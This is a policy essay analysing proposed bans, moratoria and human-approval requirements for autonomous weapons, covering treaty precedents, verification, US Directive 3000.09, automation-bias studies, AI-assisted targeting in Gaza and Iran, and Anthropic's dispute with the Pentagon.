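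In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a narrower prohibition and asked states to conclude it by 2026. According to the passage quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the treaty would prohibit weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance" with IHL, and would regulate the rest. Read literally, the "and" means the prohibition would not cover a weapon that a human oversees, even if the weapon cannot comply with IHL.

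Human Rights Watch wants the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, though it told the GGE in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that this could wait for treaty negotiations. The truck-hunting drone would remain legal under such a rule because it targets the truck, not the driver.

A government can also renounce the weapons on its own, by law or by policy, and can reverse the decision just as freely. Heyns praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a form of moratorium, since it barred development and fielding unless officials completed certain procedures. The directive was closer to an approval process, because a programme could go ahead once officials had completed those procedures.

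### The case for stopping early

The argument for a halt combines four claims: nobody can use the weapons lawfully, weapons get used and spread once they exist, stopping development early is easier than removing the weapons later, and a ban would bind enough of the states that matter.

Heyns thought it foreseeable that autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law in certain circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers. He therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to deploy them to show that a specific use should be allowed. This supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, because a manufacturer might one day supply the proof. The legal case for a permanent ban is strongest for weapons that attack people.

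Heyns cited aircraft as evidence that weapons get used once they exist. Armies at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and ruled out attacks because of the harm they expected. They dropped that restraint when attacking from the air promised an advantage. He expected autonomous weapons to spread the same way, through sales and imitation, and eventually to reach armed groups that pay less attention to rules.

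Armies sometimes hold back weapons they own. Britain and Germany both had poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, because each feared retaliation in kind and gas was awkward to use. They may be less likely to hold back a drone that finds trucks despite jamming, since it would be useful every day. The objection that the parts are already widely available is harder to answer. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that find and shoot targets by themselves. A treaty between states will not stop a competent hobbyist, but it could prevent the mass production of tested weapons, which armed groups would otherwise buy or capture.

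The claim about timing rests on a dilemma that Heyns took from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to control it well, and once it exists, the interests behind it may be too strong for people to control it. Armed drones illustrate the second problem. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, which inspectors could have checked by looking for bomb bays and guns. But in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he counted around 40 countries that already had armed drones and would not give them up soon. He thought autonomous weapons that search an area did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine, and that states might have only a few years left to prevent them.

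That was too optimistic about radar-hunting weapons, since the Harpy already searched an area, but it was more accurate about weapons that search for people. The first half of the dilemma is also an argument against an early ban, because drafters who do not know what the weapons will look like may prohibit the wrong thing. A moratorium avoids this problem better than a permanent ban because it gives states time to find out.

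The case for a ban is weakest on participation. Altmann reported in 2024 that more than 100 states had called for a legally binding instrument and 10 were opposed, but those counts don't show how many of the weapons a ban would stop. He also warned that once one important state deploys such weapons, fear of falling behind will push others to follow. If so, a ban that a few major military powers refuse to join may not hold among the rest. Supporters can reply that a treaty also affects states outside it, by shrinking the export market and making use of the weapons more politically damaging. The strength of that effect depends on how much the holdouts want the weapon, and forgoing this one could put them at a serious military disadvantage.

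### The dignity argument

Some opponents would want a ban even if the weapons complied perfectly with IHL. Heyns asked whether it would still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill if autonomous weapons obeyed IHL and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them. The argument applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

Heyns reasoned that somebody has to decide to kill and bear the moral burden of each death. A person who deliberates can choose not to shoot, even when the law would allow it. A machine has no morality and cannot die, so it can neither bear that burden nor deliberate. Heyns also reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that IHL implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force, so any death decided on by a machine would be arbitrary. Human Rights Watch (2013) took the same view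 in a letter calling for treaties and national laws that require a human being always to make the decision to use lethal force against another.

One objection to the dignity argument is that people already die in war without anyone considering them individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment, but someone also chose to launch the drone, so the difference is one of degree. A more serious objection is that autonomous weapons might save lives. If a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, the families of the people it spared might not think a human decision was worth the extra deaths. Heyns acknowledged that, for some, rejecting the technology altogether could mean failing to protect life.

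The argument also supports a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons much better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It gives no reason to forbid an autonomous gun from shooting down a missile, and only a weak reason to forbid a drone from destroying an unoccupied radar site. Governments that reject the argument's moral premise will need another reason to join even the narrower ban.

### What a ban adds when use is already unlawful

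If no soldier could use a weapon in compliance with IHL, every attack with it is already illegal, so a new rule against using it seems redundant. Most of what a ban could add would apply in the years before anyone uses the weapon.

Legal reviews may not stop a programme during development. Heyns describes them as a process of introspection that depends on good faith. If a government's reviewers object only to some uses of a weapon, it may finish building the weapon and rely on commanders to avoid those uses. A ban on development would stop the programme before a factory, a budget and a military unit depended on it. The GGE has removed "design and development" from its text.

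IHL's rules on attacks do not stop a government from producing and stockpiling drones that cannot comply with them. If a war goes badly, a commander with 10,000 of these drones in storage will be strongly tempted to use them, and the legal advice against doing so will be years old. Under a ban on production and stockpiling, a government that decides to break the rules must first build the weapons, which takes time and may attract notice.

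Companies that export autonomous weapons do not carry out the attacks themselves. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to approve exports that they know would be used for war crimes, but an exporting government can often say that it did not know. The buyer may know even less. The Future Society, a policy organisation, describes African governments that rely on suppliers' claims about how a weapon identifies targets and often cannot check them. A ban on transferring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law would make the exporting state responsible for checking compliance, and that state has better access to the manufacturer and its test results.

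Stigma is harder to measure. Once a treaty has put a weapon in the same category as poison gas, banks may refuse to finance it and allies may refuse to fight beside an army that uses it. Stigma can influence states that never signed the treaty, but it takes years to build and does little to restrain a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

The gain in clarity depends almost entirely on the kind of ban. Under existing law, people can argue about how many civilians were on the road and what the commander knew each time the truck-hunting drone strikes. A ban on weapons that attack people would replace much of that argument with a question about how the weapon works. The argument would continue under a ban on weapons that "cannot comply", because every government will say that its own weapons can. If such a ban covers only use, it does little more than publicly restate the law. It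 would be much more useful if it also covered development, stockpiling and transfer, and if someone other than the weapon's owner could question the owner's judgement that it complies.

### What inspectors could see

An inspector examining the truck-hunting drone would see an airframe, a camera, a radio and a warhead, the same parts as in a lawful drone that waits for a pilot's command. Kallenborn writes that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon.

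Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reports the common view that states will never allow it. He adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret. Altmann points out that an army could pass the inspection and load a different version soon afterwards. He concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. A US national commission on AI had also called arms control of autonomous weapons technically unverifiable for the time being.

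CSET's *AI Verification* suggests checking whether a weapon contains AI chips and which subsystems they control. Inspectors could also detect later changes to approved software by storing its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software does. Kallenborn argues that the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, but that the presence of one proves little, because it may only steer the drone to a target that a person has chosen. The first inference works for drones that recognise trucks by camera, but would fail for the Harpy, an autonomous weapon that Israel built long before such chips existed.

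Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud propose checking attacks afterwards instead. A treaty would require a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander, while the weapon would keep its own record of when it fired. Software would compute a hash of each record, and the station would send its hash to the weapon straight after the attack to prove that the radio link was working. Inspectors would at first collect only the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Months later, when the details no longer mattered militarily, they could ask for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they seemed suspicious, and check them against the hashes.

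The truck-hunting drone destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit its data just before impact. If jamming had cut the link, the attack would leave no valid record. The missing record would incriminate the army only if the inspectors knew that the attack had happened. An army could hide attacks by leaving some drones out of its records, or by saying that a shell hit the truck. The scheme therefore also needs evidence that the army does not control, such as witnesses, online video and wreckage.

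Kallenborn notes that Ukraine and Russia lose so many drones that both have fielded more than a million, and that investigators can recover flight logs and images from the wreckage. He considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence of autonomy, but some simple attack drones have no command link because a person entered the target's coordinates before launch. Very fast reactions, or hundreds of drones adapting to events together, also suggest autonomy, although drones on pre-programmed routes can look similar. Military drones may encrypt or destroy their data, so the evidence will be incomplete. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at some 1,300 facilities. Drones are so much more numerous that inspectors could examine only a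 tiny sample of them.

All of these methods detect use or possession. Enforcing a ban on development would require evidence from laboratories and ministries, and the first difficulty would be deciding what counts as development. Heyns warned that autonomous weapons combine technologies with many purposes. For example, the Dutch studies of how well software recognises tanks in snow or under netting would help a decision-support system as much as an autonomous weapon. A ban on that research would be nearly impossible to enforce and would make lawful weapons less accurate.

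It would be more workable to draw the line when engineers connect the recognition software to the warhead, so that a match can trigger a strike without a person. Before that, a developer can plausibly claim that the software has another purpose. The main evidence would be flight tests, production contracts, training manuals and budgets, which states could be required to declare. Altmann suggests exchanging photographs and dimensions of remotely operated weapons, as European states did with tanks, and letting observers attend manoeuvres.

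Even with honest declarations, a government could legally develop everything except the missing connection and add it when war came, since writing it may take only a few weeks. A development ban would still deny the government years of testing that connection, so its first autonomous weapons would probably be less reliable. This would give its army a reason not to depend on them, which could spare civilians. But a desperate government might use them anyway, and their unreliability could then put civilians at greater risk.

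Weak verification has not stopped states from agreeing to other bans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and has been notoriously violated by its parties, and that no one has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States can tolerate some cheating if the cheater gains little, but they would worry more if the banned weapon could react faster than people can.

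### Blinding lasers and landmines

Supporters of an early ban often cite blinding lasers. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had used them widely before then, and none has since. The decision shows that the forum now discussing autonomous weapons can act early and by consensus.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a poor precedent for halting development. It prohibits using and transferring the lasers, but not developing, producing or stockpiling them. Armies also gave up little by accepting it, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier and could keep their laser rangefinders and target designators, which remain lawful even if they blind someone by accident. The protocol distinguishes prohibited lasers from permitted ones by what their designers intended. Under a similar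 test, the manufacturer of an autonomous truck-hunting drone could say that it had designed the drone for use with a pilot and added the autonomous mode only as a backup.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention on landmines covers more activities and banned a weapon that had been in use for decades. Mines are also the closer parallel, since the ICRC regards them as crude autonomous weapons. The American Society of International Law notes that the convention prohibits using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, and that 164 countries had ratified it by March 2025. The United States, China, India, Israel and Russia had not.

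On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said in the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to use new weapons. Finland, which shares a long border with Russia, was still deliberating, according to the Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*, and then decided to leave as well. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that Poland's prime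 minister was also considering withdrawing from the treaty against cluster munitions.

The Baltic and Polish ministers thought the mine ban restricted only the defenders, because the army they expected to fight was not bound by it. They did not claim that mines had become more discriminating, and they insisted that their countries would remain committed to IHL and the protection of civilians, as LRT's *Baltics, Poland to exit anti-personnel mine ban convention* reports. A state on the same border could make the same argument about autonomous weapons.

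The convention's withdrawal rules also encourage governments to leave early. A party must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that wants mines to defend against an expected invasion therefore cannot safely wait until the invasion begins to withdraw. The same rule in a treaty on autonomous weapons would keep parties bound during a war, but might lead some to withdraw beforehand.

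Most parties have stayed in the landmine convention, and most of them do not border Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise hold for states that face no powerful enemy outside the ban. It would be least secure where a large war is most likely and the weapons would do the most harm.

### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can act before governments agree. In February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

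US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

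Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons mainly for technical reasons. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails they needed did not exist. He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. Anthropic's position was thus closer to a moratorium on one product than to a call for a ban.

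The government objected to a company setting limits on lawful military operations. According to the court, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, later defended the Pentagon's position, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

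Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation and told defence contractors to stop working with the company (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

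The dispute raises the same question as a ban on weapons that cannot comply, which is who decides whether a weapon can. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide. Amodei told officials that Anthropic's limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail, information that a legal reviewer needs and may not have. A supplier's refusal can therefore serve as an extra check on the review, but a weak one, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Hegseth had said that it would.

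Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled largely for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and set aside the designation under one of the laws. The court also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

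The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning of the 2-1 majority. The statute covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the judges held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority's reading stands, other suppliers will find it much more expensive to refuse the Pentagon's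 terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

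## Keeping a human decision over weapon release

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in weapons that kill on their own, but its terms let officers use the model to help find targets. A government can apply the same distinction to every weapon it owns, so that the machine searches for, identifies and proposes targets, and a person decides on each attack. An army that followed this rule could keep the truck-hunting drone's camera and recognition software. It would give up only the drone's ability to strike a truck that nobody had chosen.

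### Approval, veto and mission approval

Under this option, a person must consider and approve a specific target before the weapon can attack, and is free to refuse. An official can truthfully say that humans are involved under this option or either of two looser arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | If the person does nothing | If jamming cuts the link first |
|---|---|---|---|
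| Approval of each attack | Whether to attack this truck | The drone holds fire | The drone holds fire |
| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop an attack | The drone attacks | The drone attacks, unless its designers made it stop |
| Approval of a mission | Where, when and what kind of target to attack | The drone attacks | The drone attacks |

Both a veto and an approval requirement let an operator at a screen prevent a strike, but with only a veto, the strike goes ahead if the operator is too busy, tired or unsure to act. If the drone needs approval, the same hesitation means the army loses the target. The veto is an even weaker safeguard when one operator supervises ten drones and three of them find possible targets at once.

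The same drone can often work in any of these ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. Anduril markets it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, a person stays in charge because of the army's procedures, which the army can change quickly.

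A person may also approve several targets together. This still counts as a decision on each attack if a single look is enough to establish the status of every target, as it might be for six tanks in a column. Approving a list of 40 names does not count unless somebody has examined the evidence on each name.

### Three phrases that leave room for autonomy

Campaigners, the United States and the GGE each have their own phrase for the role people must play, but none requires a person to approve every attack.

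The campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing, it said that users need predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the chance to intervene in time. It also said that somebody must be accountable. A drone that searches for hours out of contact with its operators is unlikely to meet these conditions, but a Phalanx gun whose crew watches the screen might well meet them. Governments have not agreed on a definition, and the term can be interpreted broadly. British defence doctrine refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

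The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is more permissive. Just Security reports that it has no formal definition either. It also reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. Officials can therefore decide that a commander's judgement at launch is enough and that no human judgement is needed when the weapon fires.

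The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over a weapon's use and effects. The word "control" matters because a commander can exercise judgement once, at launch, and have no influence afterwards. It suggests limits that still apply after launch, such as a boundary or a timer. But the phrase cannot mean that someone must approve each strike, because the draft applies only to weapons that engage targets without human intervention. A drone that needs approval before each strike falls outside that definition.

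The United States refused to accept "human control" at the GGE's session in March 2026. It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), a disarmament campaigner writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Under that wording, a commander who launched a drone after honest and careful judgement would meet the standard, even if he could no longer control it an hour later. A government that wants people to approve every attack needs plainer wording, such as "no weapon may attack a target that a person has not selected".

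### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on these weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Congress then added a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The requirements below come from the 2023 version, and a later revision may have changed them.

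1. Officials check whether the directive covers the weapon. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.
2. They decide whether the weapon needs a senior review. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected does not. Nor does a supervised defensive system that fires at objects, such as incoming missiles, to protect a base, ship or vehicle.
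3. For most other autonomous weapons, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
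4. Developers test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
5. Senior officials review it again before fielding. They check the test results, the operators' training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
6. Commanders must use the weapon as approved, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

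The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human decision for each attack. It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override but that select and engage targets without further input. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the update in 2022, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement that does not exist. In June 2026 a defence official made the same mistake, telling NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

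The directive indirectly encourages human selection, because a weapon that attacks only targets its operator has chosen avoids two rounds of senior review. Shortening those reviews would weaken this incentive. A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if a rapid update sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already argued that the rejection of Anthropic's limits suggested the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

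Congress could require human approval for weapon release by law, but the Senate Armed Services Committee chose not to in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would instead require "appropriate levels of human judgment", supervision and a means of stopping the weapon. The bill would forbid using AI or autonomy to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, but for other weapons it would let the Pentagon determine what level of human judgment is appropriate.

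Another gap, which affects this option more than any other, is that the directive covers weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets can go unreviewed. A bad proposal may kill as many people as a bad drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A government that relies on people to check the software's proposals has good reason to test the software too.

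### When the chosen vehicle disappears

Suppose the operator of the truck-hunting drone watches soldiers load a truck with shells, marks it on the screen and orders an attack. Ten seconds later, jamming cuts the link. The software tracks the truck round a bend and strikes it. The drone meets the definition because a person decided on this attack and the software carried it out. The American directive would call it semi-autonomous. Ukraine used similar technology in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, operators chose the targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

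Even if an operator locked the drone onto a truck before the link failed, the attack could still be unlawful. Ten seconds later, the operator's information is about as current as a gunner's when a shell lands, but after ten minutes the truck may be outside a hospital, and nobody can call the drone off. A rule that allows locked targets must therefore limit how long the drone may continue without its link.

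Suppose the truck drives into a wood and the drone loses track of it. The drone searches nearby, finds another truck of the same model and dives at it. Nobody decided to attack this second truck. The operator approved the first strike after seeing soldiers load the first truck, so that approval does not cover the second, even if it also turns out to hold shells. The drone became an autonomous weapon when it switched targets. The directive supports this, since it says that a particular model of tank or aircraft is not a "specific target group" that an operator can select.

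A drone that loses its target truck behind a barn and picks up a truck on the other side is harder to classify. If its designers meant it to resume only with the original truck and it confused the two, a person still made the decision, and the weapon missed, as guided missiles sometimes do. If they meant it to take the nearest match, the drone made a new selection. The wreckage would not show which had happened, and because the American definition depends on what a weapon is "intended" to engage, a manufacturer could describe every substitution as an error. It would be safer to make the drone abandon its attack after losing sight of the target for more than a second or two, and to test how often it still switches vehicles.

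Groups of targets raise the same problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may find and attack them individually. If a person must decide on each attack, the drones may strike only tanks they can still connect to the formation the commander chose. A government might want to let them strike any tank in the area, since tanks are military objectives by nature, but it would then be relying on the type of target rather than on a human decision.

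### What the person must know

An operator who sees a red box around a truck and the label "92% military vehicle" cannot apply the law. The operator cannot tell from the score why the truck is a target, and on a busy road, as the highway example showed, the truck may not even have a 92% chance of being military.

To meet the requirement of distinction, the operator needs evidence about the particular truck being targeted, such as recent footage of soldiers loading it, and should see the original images as well as the software's label. If the target is a person, a still picture isn't enough, because the person may be surrendering by the time of the strike. The proportionality estimate also has to be current, and as a precaution someone must have considered whether using a smaller warhead or waiting ten minutes would spare people nearby.

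One person rarely knows everything needed to judge an attack. An analyst may know a truck's history, while a weapons specialist knows the blast radius and the commander knows how badly the enemy needs shells. The person who approves the attack doesn't have to repeat their work, but must be able to question them and get an answer before the target moves on.

The time needed to check a proposed target varies too much for a rule in minutes. An officer may need only seconds to check a tank column in an empty desert, whereas confirming who is inside a house can take days of surveillance. It makes more sense to limit proposals to the number reviewers can check properly. The GGE on LAWS draft does not include such a limit, but it calls for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

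### Whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong, and the reviewer approves all 90 correct ones. The number of wrong targets attacked then depends on how many of the other 10 the reviewer rejects.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong targets approved | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10% |
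| 5 of 10 | 5 | 95 | about 5% |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 91 | about 1% |

Careful review requires enough staff. If the software proposes 60 targets an hour and each review takes five minutes, five reviewers must work without pause. If each of them rests for 15 minutes in every hour, the unit needs seven. A single reviewer would have one minute per target. At this pace the software proposes 1,440 targets a day. If 10% of them, or 144, are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they would still approve 72 wrong targets a day. Even a low error rate can therefore lead to many wrongful strikes when software proposes so many targets.

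A second reviewer would help less than it seems, because two people who look at the same image with the same label are likely to miss the same errors. Even if the second caught half of the errors the first missed, two or three wrong targets would remain out of the original ten.

The best-known failures in combat involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed, which would have removed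 one independent check.

Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had received an order to ready its launchers, not to fire. The battery was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. A person had approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, but the F/A-18's pilot died because the battery's crew had only a veto and did not use it in time.

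The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software, and called for more operator control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, a false alarm was likely even if the system rarely misclassified aircraft. These cases show that crews under pressure can accept a false alarm, but they don't show how often this happens.

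In an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants gave a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore lead a reviewer to rely on it too much, unless the course covers how the software fails.

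A second study, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, found much stronger deference. In two experiments with more than 500 people in all, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilian victims to make them take the task seriously. Participants then briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, and had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot commented on each choice. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The robot's advice was random, so the changes made their answers less accurate.

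The participants in both studies were ordinary members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers may do better, though they may also be more tired and hurried. No published experiment has measured how often officers catch errors when they review real targets. On this evidence, a reviewer who has a minute and sees only what the software shows is more likely to catch half the errors than nine in ten.

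Reviewers also make mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to decide in close combat, because soldiers can infer intent from context, such as whether a child crouching by the road is playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

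Ramos also thinks the outcome might have been different if software had compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. Armies could have such software look for reasons not to strike. Reviewers can check a warning such as "a bus stopped here four minutes ago", whereas seeing a high confidence score encourages them to agree.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The most detailed account of such reviews in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed one officer could clear 180 names an hour.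 If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts a person decides on every attack, but the accounts differ on how much that person did before deciding, and the public has no records that could settle the question.

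Less is known about the American strikes on Iran in 2026. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. It also writes that early in the war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. These reports do not establish that AI proposed the school as a target. A defence official told NOTUS that the military always keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The official did not say how long people spent on each target or what they saw.

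The pace alone does not prove that the reviews were careless. A thousand attacks in a day is about 42 an hour, and four reviewers on duty at all times could give each one five minutes. But if the data on the school was out of date, a reviewer could not have learned about the children by spending five minutes on the same file. The reviewer would have needed a recent image or another source, and a reason to look for one.

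### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

Supporters of human approval also argue that someone must answer for each death. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible when civilians die, and that nobody can when a truly autonomous weapon chooses the target. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they cannot control what it later does. The commander did not choose the target, and the weapon itself cannot meaningfully be punished. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for anyone to control fully but not responsible enough to be blamed.

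Human Rights Watch made the legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. The law also often gives the military and its contractors immunity from victims' lawsuits.

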